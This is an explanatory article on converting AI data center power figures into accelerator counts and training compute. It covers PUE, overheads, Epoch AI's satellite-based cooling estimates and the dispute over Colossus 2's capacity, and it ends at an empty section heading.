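# Converting data center megawatts into accelerator counts and training compute

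## The calculation from site power to training compute

An AI data center is a building, or group of nearby buildings, that houses computers with chips made for artificial intelligence. Companies use these sites to develop AI models and run them for customers. Outsiders have good reason to ask how much computing a company can put into developing a single model, because models that took more computing to develop have generally been more capable, and lawmakers have begun to rely on that relation. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and puts extra duties on its provider, once developing it has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

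Companies rarely publish the number of chips at a site, and they publish even less about what the chips are doing. Electricity use is harder to hide, because a large site needs a grid connection or its own power plant and has to get rid of the heat its computers give off. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research organization's public database of AI data centers, lists cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse in satellite images. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and capacity. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, treats megawatts as one of the most useful stand-ins for computing capacity because operators hardly ever report the performance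 of their hardware.

The calculation starts from the site's power, which is visible, and estimates two hidden quantities: how many chips the site can run and how large a training run those chips could carry out.

### Power, chips and operations

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is the amount it draws over some period. A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour, so a site that draws 100 MW for a full day uses 2,400 MWh. News reports sometimes confuse the two. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Seattle, which uses about 9 million MWh a year. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of roughly 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). The calculation from power to chips uses megawatts throughout because the number of chips a site can run at once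 depends on the power available at that moment, not on the energy used over a year.

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), especially Nvidia's, though Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Accelerators sit in servers alongside general-purpose processors, memory and network cards. A server is the smallest unit in a data center that functions by itself. Nvidia's DGX H100 server, for example, holds eight H100 GPUs. A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers and connects them to power and the network. In some recent designs, the rack is effectively one large machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall.

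Developers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. Training makes a model by processing a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. The same machines can usually do either, and Pilz and Heim note that operators typically use their training clusters for inference too. You cannot tell from a building's power supply which of the two its machines are doing.

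The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The speed of a chip is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two differ in the same way as energy and power, but many writers use "FLOPs" for both. In an example from Epoch AI, the AI processor in Apple's 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion operations per second, while training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in total. At that rate, the iPad would need a little over 10^13 seconds, or some 400,000 years. A data center finishes in months because it runs many faster chips at once.

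### The two formulas

The first formula turns a site's power into a number of chips:

Accelerators = facility power / (peak PUE × TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)

Facility power is the most electricity the whole site can draw at once, including cooling and electrical losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness at full capacity) is facility power divided by IT power, the part that reaches computing equipment. TDP, or thermal design power, is the maker's rated maximum sustained power for one accelerator. Server overhead is the power of the AI servers divided by the total TDP of their accelerators. IT overhead is IT power divided by AI server power, and it accounts for separate network, storage and other equipment.

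Dividing facility power by peak PUE gives IT power. Dividing that by IT overhead gives the power of the AI servers, dividing again by server overhead gives the power of the accelerators alone, and dividing by the TDP of one accelerator gives the number of accelerators. (If TDP is in watts, facility power must be too.) Epoch AI publishes the relation between facility power and IT power separately from the relation between IT power and chips, and the formula above combines them. Epoch often estimates IT power first, from the type and number of cooling units in a satellite image. In that case, it needs peak PUE only to calculate facility power, not the chip count. Where a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch calculates power from them and uses the result to check the cooling estimate. It considers the chip-based figure more trustworthy but can seldom obtain one.

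The second formula turns chips into a training run:

Training FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × MFU × training share × run length in seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the highest rate of arithmetic that the maker specifies for one accelerator at a given numerical precision. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the rate of arithmetic that the model's training requires, divided by the accelerators' peak rate. Training share is the fraction of the accelerators that the developer assigns to this run. Run length is the time from the start of the run to its end.

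Most of this product is standard. Erben and colleagues multiply the number of GPUs by peak performance, duration and utilization. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives developers the same formula for checking whether they have passed a legal threshold. In one of its examples, the developer of a language model reported 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission uses a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50% to calculate 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

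That version omits training share because a developer already knows how many chips the run used. An outsider who starts from a building knows at best how many chips it holds, and has to guess how many of them worked on the model in question. The European Commission expects developers to get within 30% of the true figure by any method they choose, and developers have the usage logs to do it. They can also ignore the hardware and calculate operations from the model's design, as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). Outsiders mostly can't use this method because, as Erben and colleagues point out, developers may regard a model's architecture and the size of its training data as proprietary.

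### Hardware and use

The first formula uses only properties of equipment. Transformers, chillers and servers have ratings that appear in data sheets and permits and stay the same unless the equipment changes. The second formula depends mostly on the developer's decisions. The developer alone chooses the training share and the run length, and MFU depends largely on how well its engineers have fitted the model to the machines. Peak FLOP/s is listed on a data sheet, but the relevant figure depends on the precision at which the developer chooses to train.

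A poor estimate of peak PUE or either overhead will be wrong by only a limited factor. These ratios cannot fall below one, because a site's power capacity must at least cover its computers, and a server's must at least cover its chips. Operators also have good reason to keep the ratios low, since they cannot sell power used elsewhere as computing. The training share is harder to bound because it can be anything from zero to one, and it can change from week to week without any construction. Even if an analyst knows a site's power exactly, the site may be running no training at all.

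Different combinations of the factors of use can also give the same training compute. At the same MFU, a run that occupies half a site for 100 days takes as many FLOP as one that occupies the whole of the same site for 50 days. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and other owners. Epoch AI observes that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret, so even a flawless analysis of the hardware may not show who uses it or how much of it they use.

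The first formula estimates how many accelerators a site could power, which may be more than the owner has installed. The substation looks the same even if only half the racks are filled.

### From a rule of thumb to a database

In July 2023, Pilz and Heim wrote that a typical new data center had a capacity of about 20 MW and could host some 16,000 H100s. In a footnote, they divided 20,000 kW by 10.2 kW, the power capacity of a DGX H100 server, and multiplied by the server's eight GPUs to get 15,686. The 10.2 kW rating covers a complete server, so the calculation includes server overhead. It leaves out cooling and separate network equipment, which amounts to setting peak PUE and IT overhead to one. Pilz and Heim called the estimate simplified. Their own survey puts the hardware's share of a data center's electricity at about 70 to 90%, and correcting for that alone lowers the estimate to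 between 11,000 and 14,000 GPUs.

The rule is also out of date because it is based on a single chip. The largest site that Epoch AI now lists, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of IT power. The 2023 calculation would convert that to about 977,000 H100s. Epoch puts the site's computing rate at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses other chips as a number of H100s. Most of the difference comes from newer chips that do more arithmetic per watt. Pilz and Heim had listed this change in efficiency as one limit of using megawatts as a proxy. The other limits they listed were that hardware efficiency differs between sites and that a published power figure may include cooling and spare capacity.

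Researchers who study the energy use and carbon emissions of AI do much the same calculation in reverse, often starting from the chip-hours a developer has reported for a model and estimating the electricity used. According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025), many such estimates multiply the rated maximum power of the chips or servers by the reported training time. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) adds a factor for how hard the chips work and a PUE for the building. Because energy is power multiplied by time, these estimates use the two together, whereas the calculation from site power uses time only in the last step, as the length of the run.

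Researchers disagreed for a while about whether the calculation could start from satellite images of the building. Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to extract from such images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study that recounts their argument, acknowledges that no image shows a GPU but maintains that images support broad estimates of a site's capacity and an independent check on company announcements. The two positions are fairly close, since an image can supply the power figure at the top of the first formula but the chip type has to come from another source.

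The research firm SemiAnalysis does this kind of work commercially, selling a model that tracks 5,000 facilities. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) says the model draws on public information, including property records, permits and power usage. People without a subscription cannot inspect the model.

The main public source is Epoch AI's data center database, which opened on November 4, 2025 and uses satellite images and permits to verify capacity independently. Epoch AI had earlier compiled a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, but records of that type depend mainly on company disclosures and press reports. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the database launched with 13 large sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 16, 2026,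 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. The list has since grown to 99 sites, with a combined 20.4 GW of facility power and 15.7 GW of IT power.

The most recent estimate, for December 3, 2026, is that the database covers 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed in the world, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI also has to estimate the world total. It takes that total from its own database of chip sales, which relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are hard to get (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

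The data centers missing from Epoch's database are not a random sample, because Epoch looks for the largest sites first, concentrates on those that began operating in 2024 or later, and still has most of its entries in the United States. Epoch acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant capacity. A developer with little capacity in the database may have little overall, or it may have more in older, smaller or non-U.S. data centers that Epoch has not yet examined.

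## What a megawatt figure for a site measures

The first formula starts from facility power, but the megawatts in a press report or a permit often measure something else. For example, Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, has 300 MW from the grid and about 198 MW from gas turbines, or roughly 500 MW in all, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 MW. If the 300 MW were facility power, the computers would need more electricity than the whole site can draw. Using 500 MW would give a chip count two-thirds higher than using 300 MW.

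These figures may all be accurate, since each measures something different. The useful comparison is with IT power, because the rest of the formula converts IT power into a chip count.

### Grid connections, turbines and backup generators

The size of a grid connection can change before it is final. The developer requests an amount, the utility studies the request and approves some or all of it, and then the lines and substations take time to build. In May 2025, according to Cleanview, the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was supplying Colossus 1 with 150 MW and had a request for 150 MW more. For the newer Colossus 2, it was studying a range of 260 MW to 1.1 GW because xAI (as SpaceXAI was then called) had not submitted a final request. Colossus 2 still had no grid power a year later.

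Grid connection requests usually exceed a site's current IT power because they cover cooling and often buildings not yet built. A connection already in service can be smaller than the IT power if the owner also generates electricity. At Colossus 1, the grid supplies 300 MW, which is 40 MW less than the IT power. The grid can also limit how far a site grows. Oracle's Larry Ellison spoke of as many as 20 buildings at OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, but The Information reported that the grid operator could supply only eight for the time being.

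Analysts can estimate the capacity of a grid connection from satellite images if they already know the capacity of a similar substation. At Colossus 1, the utility had published a map that labeled one planned substation as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists study inferred that another substation of about the same size would also provide 150 MW, which agreed with the extra 150 MW that the utility expected to deliver. The labeled substation turned out to supply 142 MW, and an older one next to it supplied the other 8 MW.

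On-site generating capacity tends to exceed IT power, sometimes by a lot. The turbines must power the cooling equipment as well as the computers, and a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines serving Colossus 2, with a combined capacity of roughly 1.3 GW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* calculated that the site's generation could support about 900 MW of IT power a month later.

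Turbine counts go out of date quickly. Groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines at the plant, Mississippi's environmental regulator then put the number at 46, and the satellite count in May was 59. Permits can overstate or understate what is installed. The regulator had approved 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them, and the turbines on the site were separate, temporary units. xAI had also ordered 1.9 GW of larger turbines. Adding up everything installed, permitted and ordered gives 4.4 GW, nearly three times the 1,531 MW of IT power that Epoch AI projected for early 2027. The Federation of American Scientists study recounts that xAI's permits at Colossus 1 covered 15 turbines, while aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35.

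Batteries also have a rating in megawatts. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 1 has about 120 MW of them, but leaves them out of its 500 MW total. A battery only returns electricity it has stored, so it can cover a short peak without raising the power a site can sustain.

Epoch AI finds that operators often size backup generators to carry a site's full peak load. At those sites, the generators' combined capacity is close to facility power and so above IT power. Some sites have much less backup, and this is increasingly true of the largest ones. An operator that can tolerate losing some servers during an outage can buy fewer generators, and their combined capacity may then be well below IT power. An analyst therefore can't tell from the generator count alone whether a site is small and fully backed up or large and partly backed up.

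### Planned and current capacity

Large sites open in stages, so a site's megawatt figure also depends on the date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated in November that the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had 1,037 MW of IT power and would have 1,925 MW in 2028. People cite both figures, and a chip count based on the second would be almost double the count for 2026.

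Construction news can make a planned site sound like a working one. When the developer Crusoe announced that it had "topped off" the eighth building at Abilene, it meant the structural frame was up. The Information pointed out that the chips still had to be installed before the site could reach its planned 1.2 GW.

The Federation of American Scientists study describes a clearer case in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, that would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork was at best nearing completion. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. In November 2025, about a year after the 100 MW announcement,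 an image showed significant progress on the roof, but the site almost certainly had no working IT power.

### Power inside an operating site

Once a site is running, four of its capacities normally fall in a fixed order. Facility power is the largest because it covers everything, and Epoch AI usually takes it to be 1.2 or 1.4 times IT power. Cooling capacity, the rate at which the site can remove heat, comes next. It exceeds IT power because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Server power is lower than IT power because it leaves out separate network and storage equipment. (The "compute power" in SpaceX's stock market filing is server power, on Epoch's reading.)

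Average consumption is lower than facility power because sites do not run at full capacity all the time. It can still be higher or lower than IT power because it includes electricity for cooling.

Companies don't always say which of these they mean. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites 1.4 GW of compute capacity from the company's quarterly report. Epoch's estimates of IT power for the two Colossus sites that summer total 1,286 MW. The 9% gap could come from a broader definition of capacity, equipment elsewhere, or error in the estimates.

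### Estimating IT power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove the heat from its computers. Most modern AI data centers have this equipment outdoors or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI uses the images to estimate IT power in four steps.

The analyst first identifies the type of equipment. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and from above they look like large blocks with a few big round fans. Air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines that release heat into the outside air, are boxier and have many small fans in a grid. Air-cooled condensers also blow air over coils without evaporating water, but they can have large fans like a cooling tower's. At Abilene, Epoch identified rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each as chillers. Seeing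 these details requires images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

Next, the analyst counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space of each unit.

These measurements then go into a regression, a formula fitted to known examples. Epoch collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found a strong relation between their physical size and their capacity. The formula for air-cooled chillers predicts capacity from the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula.

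The last step turns cooling capacity into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is the ratio of a site's cooling capacity to its IT power. Dividing the cooling capacity by this ratio gives the IT power, because it leaves out the capacity needed to remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first three steps. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute per cooling tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 watts of heat. That flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, and the model's figure is within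 1% of this.

The match is impressive, but it covers only cooling capacity. The permit doesn't show how much computing equipment is inside, so the check can't test the cooling overhead or show whether Google installed more cooling than its computers need. If an operator has spare cooling units in case some fail, or builds the cooling before the servers arrive, the model will overestimate the IT power in use.

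### How far the estimates can be wrong

The amount of heat a cooling unit can remove depends on operating conditions such as the outside temperature and fan speed. Satellite images don't show fan speed, so Epoch AI has to assume typical conditions. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction.

Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had another reference value, the predictions were 77% to 118% of that value. These results probably somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model tuned to fit certain cases will usually do worse on new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated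 from a known number of chips.

For a new site, the better guide is Epoch's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A site listed at 500 MW would have an 80% range of about 360 to 700 MW. The range can be wider when cooling is the only evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, Epoch's calculations for Colossus 1 ran from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

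Counting the equipment seems to be a small part of the problem. In August 2025, the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reported 119 air-cooled chillers at the site, with a capacity of roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. It later used SpaceX's filing to put the IT power of the first group of computers there at 239 MW. The 200 MW cooling estimate is 84% of that figure, a typical error for the model.

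Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on facility power, some direct reports and others based on Epoch's own cooling and chip models. They gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Eight such buildings would need 1,176 MW, close to the planned 1.2 GW. This agreement is weaker evidence than six separate measurements would be, since direct reports of a site's power may all go back to the developer's plans. These figures are also for facility power, which is higher than IT power. In November 2026, Epoch put the whole site's current IT power at 824 MW, so a chip count that used 1.2 GW as the IT power would be about 46% too high.

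In the first step of its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW. Air-cooled condensers remove much less heat for their size because they don't evaporate water. This type of error can be far larger than a factor of 1.4, and more careful counting won't reduce it. Epoch had reason to suspect the result because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that produced a believable number would be harder to catch.

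The method fails completely when a building has no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center building can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so estimates for it have to come from permits, company statements or other evidence. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building, and that may well happen, but the existing buildings will still be just as hard to measure.

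Temporary equipment causes a smaller problem, because it can arrive or leave between one satellite image and the next. When Epoch AI projected 1.5 GW of IT power for Colossus 2 in August 2026, the cooling it could see or expected from the building plans came to about 1,390 MW. It assumed that SpaceXAI could make up the difference with mobile coolers.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

In January 2026, Epoch used its cooling estimates to challenge a claim by Elon Musk. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua reproduces posts from both sides in *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). On January 17, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch replied that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. Epoch wrote that the site didn't have enough cooling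 to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. ITC.ua gives the cooling capacity as 350 MW.

Musk did not specify in his post what he was measuring. The site would need roughly a gigawatt to run all 550,000 GPUs. Epoch AI assigns 239 MW of IT power to about the first 110,000, and five times that is about 1.2 GW. At the same power per GPU, 350 MW of cooling would be enough for about 160,000. The claim therefore fits the planned cluster, but Musk presented it as the site's current state.

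Several estimates of the site's power are available for the months before and after the dispute:

| Date | Quantity | MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Cooling capacity | about 200 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | On-site generation | 495 | Cleanview |
| January 2026 | Cooling capacity | 350 | ITC.ua |
| January 2026 | IT power | 239 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | IT power | 490 | Epoch AI |
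| May 2026 | On-site generation | about 1,300 | Cleanview |
| June 2026 | IT power | 946 | Epoch AI |

The turbines support Epoch's argument. Colossus 2 had no grid connection, and Cleanview puts its generation at 495 MW in late 2025, with the next large group of turbines arriving between March and May. Even if the site's cooling capacity was twice the estimate, it lacked the electricity to run at 1 GW. But Epoch's objection was only about power. xAI could have installed more GPUs than it could run at full power, and counting cooling units or turbines would not show that.

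Epoch's forecast of May also agrees with its own later estimates. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the 946 MW of IT power in June would correspond to about 1.1 GW of facility power, while the April figure is well below 1 GW even at a peak PUE of 1.4. One weakness of the June estimate is that it relies on the expansion SpaceX described in its filing. Epoch AI used physical evidence to check whether the company had carried out that expansion. The cooling equipment indicated about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both close to but below 946 MW.

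Some press coverage reported that Epoch had confirmed Musk's claim. Ткаченко, in *Musk's company is the first in the world*, wrote that according to Epoch's analysts, xAI had been the first company to exceed 1 GW for AI training. The confusion may come from how Epoch presents its timelines. Epoch AI explains that each gigawatt milestone is the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached that level, but a reader can easily mistake such a date for an observation.

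On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that a connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned power company, would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), a trade report, noted that the authority had given no megawatt figure or date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Even a full gigawatt of new grid power would not necessarily add a gigawatt of computing. At Colossus 1, xAI removed temporary turbines once the substations were working, so part of the new grid supply replaced power the site already had.

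## Power usage effectiveness: from facility power to IT power

If Colossus 2 does get another gigawatt from the Tennessee Valley Authority, some of it will run cooling equipment and some will turn to heat before it reaches a computer. Analysts account for this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole site uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same period, usually a year. At a PUE of 1.2, a site uses another 0.2 kWh for every kWh its IT equipment uses, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an Amazon-funded analysis that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey posted in 2026.

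The first formula uses peak PUE, the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity (both in MW), rather than annual PUE, the ratio of the energy each uses over a year (in MWh). Companies publish annual PUE much more often, so analysts usually have to start from that and adjust it.

A site with 300 MW of facility power has 250 MW of IT power if its peak PUE is 1.2, but only 214 MW if its peak PUE is 1.4. The lower PUE gives about 17% more IT power and about 17% more chips, because the rest of the first formula divides both IT power figures by the same numbers.

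### What the overhead contains

Most of the electricity that doesn't reach the computers goes to cooling. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* puts cooling at 60 to 80% of this overhead, with chillers using the most, followed by fans and pumps. The electrical system takes another 15 to 30%. Its largest loss is in uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that keep servers running when the grid fails. Transformers also lose some power as heat when they lower the grid's voltage. Lighting and other building services use much of the rest. At a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4, the overhead is 40 MW, including 24 to 32 MW for cooling and 6 to 12 MW for electrical losses.

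Operators don't all count the same things as overhead. According to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, the company includes office space, employee cafeterias, and gyms. In an older page, *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, Google gave a fleet average PUE of 1.10 and wrote that narrower boundaries could bring it down to 1.06. That is a difference of about 4% with no change in equipment.

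### Why peak PUE is usually higher

Cooling equipment uses more power in hot weather, while the computers use about the same amount. Epoch AI therefore expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than average PUE. Google's data fit this pattern, with a fleet PUE of 1.08 in the first and last quarters of 2025, 1.10 in the second and 1.11 in the third, for an annual average of 1.09.

The difference can be larger at a single site. Google's data center in Storey County, Nevada, had a PUE of 1.22 in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.15 over the previous twelve months. A 300 MW site would have 246 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.22 and 261 MW at 1.15. The quarterly figure is an average that includes nights and mild days, so the PUE was probably even higher on the hottest afternoon. The site needs enough electrical capacity for that afternoon.

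Sites that have just opened can be an exception. When Google was testing two new data centers in 2008, it sometimes ran all the chillers and air movers at once, although there were still few servers to cool. Google writes that new facilities typically run above their design PUE because of such tests, partial loading and a lack of tuning. In early 2026, its London and Mesa, Arizona, sites were at 1.26 and 1.22, and neither had a full year of data. Google doesn't explain these values, and two other new sites were at 1.10 and 1.07. The annual PUE of a half-empty site may be higher than the peak PUE it will have once it is full, in which case adding a margin for hot days would make the estimate worse.

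### Published values and Epoch's defaults

Uptime Institute, an organization that certifies data centers, has collected PUE figures from operators since 2007. Its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52, with every facility weighted equally regardless of size. Weighting facilities by size lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

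Another common reference point is the colocation data center, where a company rents out space and power to other firms. In the SemiAnalysis article *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) used the PUE of a "typical" colocation data center to estimate the energy needed for training. According to Epoch AI, they used a value of 1.35.

| PUE | What it describes | Source |
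|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's fleet, average for 2025 | Google |
| about 1.1 | Google and Meta | SemiAnalysis |
| about 1.15 | Microsoft and Amazon | SemiAnalysis |
| 1.35 | Typical colocation data center | Patel and Nishball, according to Epoch AI |
| 1.36 | Survey average weighted by capacity, 2026 | Uptime Institute |
| 1.44 | Survey average for sites of 30 MW and more | Epoch AI, citing Uptime Institute |
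| 1.45 | Survey respondents' largest data centers, 2026 | Donnellan and colleagues |
| 1.52 | Survey average per facility, 2026 | Donnellan and colleagues |
| 1.2 (peak) | Default for hyperscalers | Epoch AI |
| 1.4 (peak) | Default for other operators | Epoch AI |

Hyperscalers are companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large fleets of data centers. Epoch's default PUE of 1.2 for them is 4 to 10% above their usual averages. That seems a sensible allowance for hot days, although Storey County's PUE in its worst quarter was already slightly above 1.2. Epoch replaces either default when it has evidence of a significantly different value. For instance, air cooling tends to result in a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling.

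The default of 1.4 for everyone else is harder to reconcile with Epoch's own sources, which include the survey average of 1.44, because a peak value should be higher than an average. The default is still defensible because the survey covers many old buildings. Donnellan and colleagues report that 27% of respondents work in data centers more than 15 years old, and that dedicated AI facilities are still few compared with conventional ones. Recent builds routinely reach 1.3 or better where the climate and design allow it. The capacity-weighted average has also fallen quickly, from 1.47 for 2023 (Davis 2024, *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms*) to 1.36 in the latest figure.

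In hot regions, a PUE of 1.4 may still be too low. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) found that only about a quarter of data centers in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa had a PUE below 1.5, even among those no more than ten years old. It attributes this partly to the climate and partly to less sophisticated cooling and a shortage of skilled staff. A few sites in the Middle East and Africa nevertheless operate below 1.3, so region alone doesn't determine a site's PUE.

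The default PUE should depend on who runs the building, which may not be the company whose models run inside it. An operator that controls its own servers can design them and the cooling together, while a colocation operator has to cool whatever equipment its tenants bring. Davis points out that hyperscalers sometimes place workloads in a colocation partner's buildings, where the PUE may be higher than the one they advertise. For a leased building, 1.4 is a better starting point than 1.2, even if the tenant is Google.

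Across the 99 sites in Epoch's database, total facility power is 1.30 times total IT power. This ratio is not evidence for the defaults, because Epoch used them to calculate many of the figures.

### Liquid cooling and server fans

Most of these averages come from buildings that cool their servers with air. AI servers increasingly use liquid, which carries heat directly from the chips. According to Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, systems with its Blackwell chips run at a PUE of around 1.25, with about 20% of the capacity still air-cooled. Nvidia claims 1.1 for the newer Vera Rubin systems, which use only liquid. At a 300 MW site, lowering PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 would raise IT power from 240 to 273 MW.

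These are a vendor's claims for its own products, and Nvidia doesn't specify whether they are annual or peak values. The distinction matters for Vera Rubin because much of the improvement comes from using water at 45°C. In many climates, outside air can cool water that warm, so the chillers run less. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Nvidia writes that outdoor dry coolers can reject the heat efficiently "for much of the year". If a site needs chillers for the rest of the year, it also needs the electrical capacity to run them, so its peak PUE would fall by less than its annual PUE.

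Liquid cooling can also raise PUE while reducing the total power a site needs. Server fans count as IT load, so removing them reduces the denominator of PUE. Suppose the 300 MW site has a PUE of 1.2, and server fans use 25 MW of its 250 MW of IT power. Switching to liquid cooling and removing the fans lowers IT power to 225 MW. If cooling and electrical losses fall only slightly, from 50 to 48 MW, the site needs 273 MW. It does the same computing with 9% less power, but its PUE has risen from 1.20 to 1.21.

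Converting to liquid cooling doesn't always raise PUE. Vertiv's *Understanding the Limitations of PUE in Evaluating Liquid Cooling Efficiency* describes an analysis by specialists from Nvidia and Vertiv, which sells cooling equipment. They studied a change from full air cooling to 75% liquid cooling, combined with changes to air and water temperatures. Total data center power fell by 10.2%, and "facility power" fell by 18.1%. Because Vertiv reports the two separately, "facility power" seems to mean the power used outside the IT equipment. On that reading, a site that began with a PUE of 1.40 would end at about 1.35, an improvement of only 3%, although it used 10% less power.

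A chip count formula should treat server fans the same way throughout. Server overhead includes fan power if the server is air-cooled. An analyst who combines the converted site's peak PUE of 1.21 with the server overhead of an air-cooled machine will subtract power for fans that aren't there, making the chip count about 10% too low.

Michael Patterson of Intel and colleagues proposed IT power usage effectiveness (ITUE), a measure that would expose the problem. Mission Critical's *Beyond PUE* defines it as the energy supplied to the IT equipment divided by the energy that reaches the equipment's electronic components, so server fans and the servers' own power supplies count as overhead. Outsiders can seldom calculate ITUE. Uptime Institute notes that operators don't commonly track fan power, because it is hidden in the IT load.

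### When the estimate already starts from IT power

Dividing by PUE is correct only if the starting figure is facility power. Epoch's estimate of 946 MW for Colossus 2 in June 2026 was already IT power. Dividing it by a PUE of 1.4 would give 676 MW and a chip count 29% too low. Even a PUE of 1.2 would make the count 17% too low.

When Epoch estimates power from cooling equipment, the cooling model gives IT power, which Epoch multiplies by peak PUE to get facility power. An analyst who starts from the facility figure has to divide by the same peak PUE, or the chip count will no longer match the cooling estimate.

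The opposite mistake, treating facility power as IT power, makes the chip count 20% too high if peak PUE is 1.2 and 40% too high if it is 1.4. When two power figures for the same site and date differ by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, one may be facility power and the other IT power.

### How much error PUE can cause

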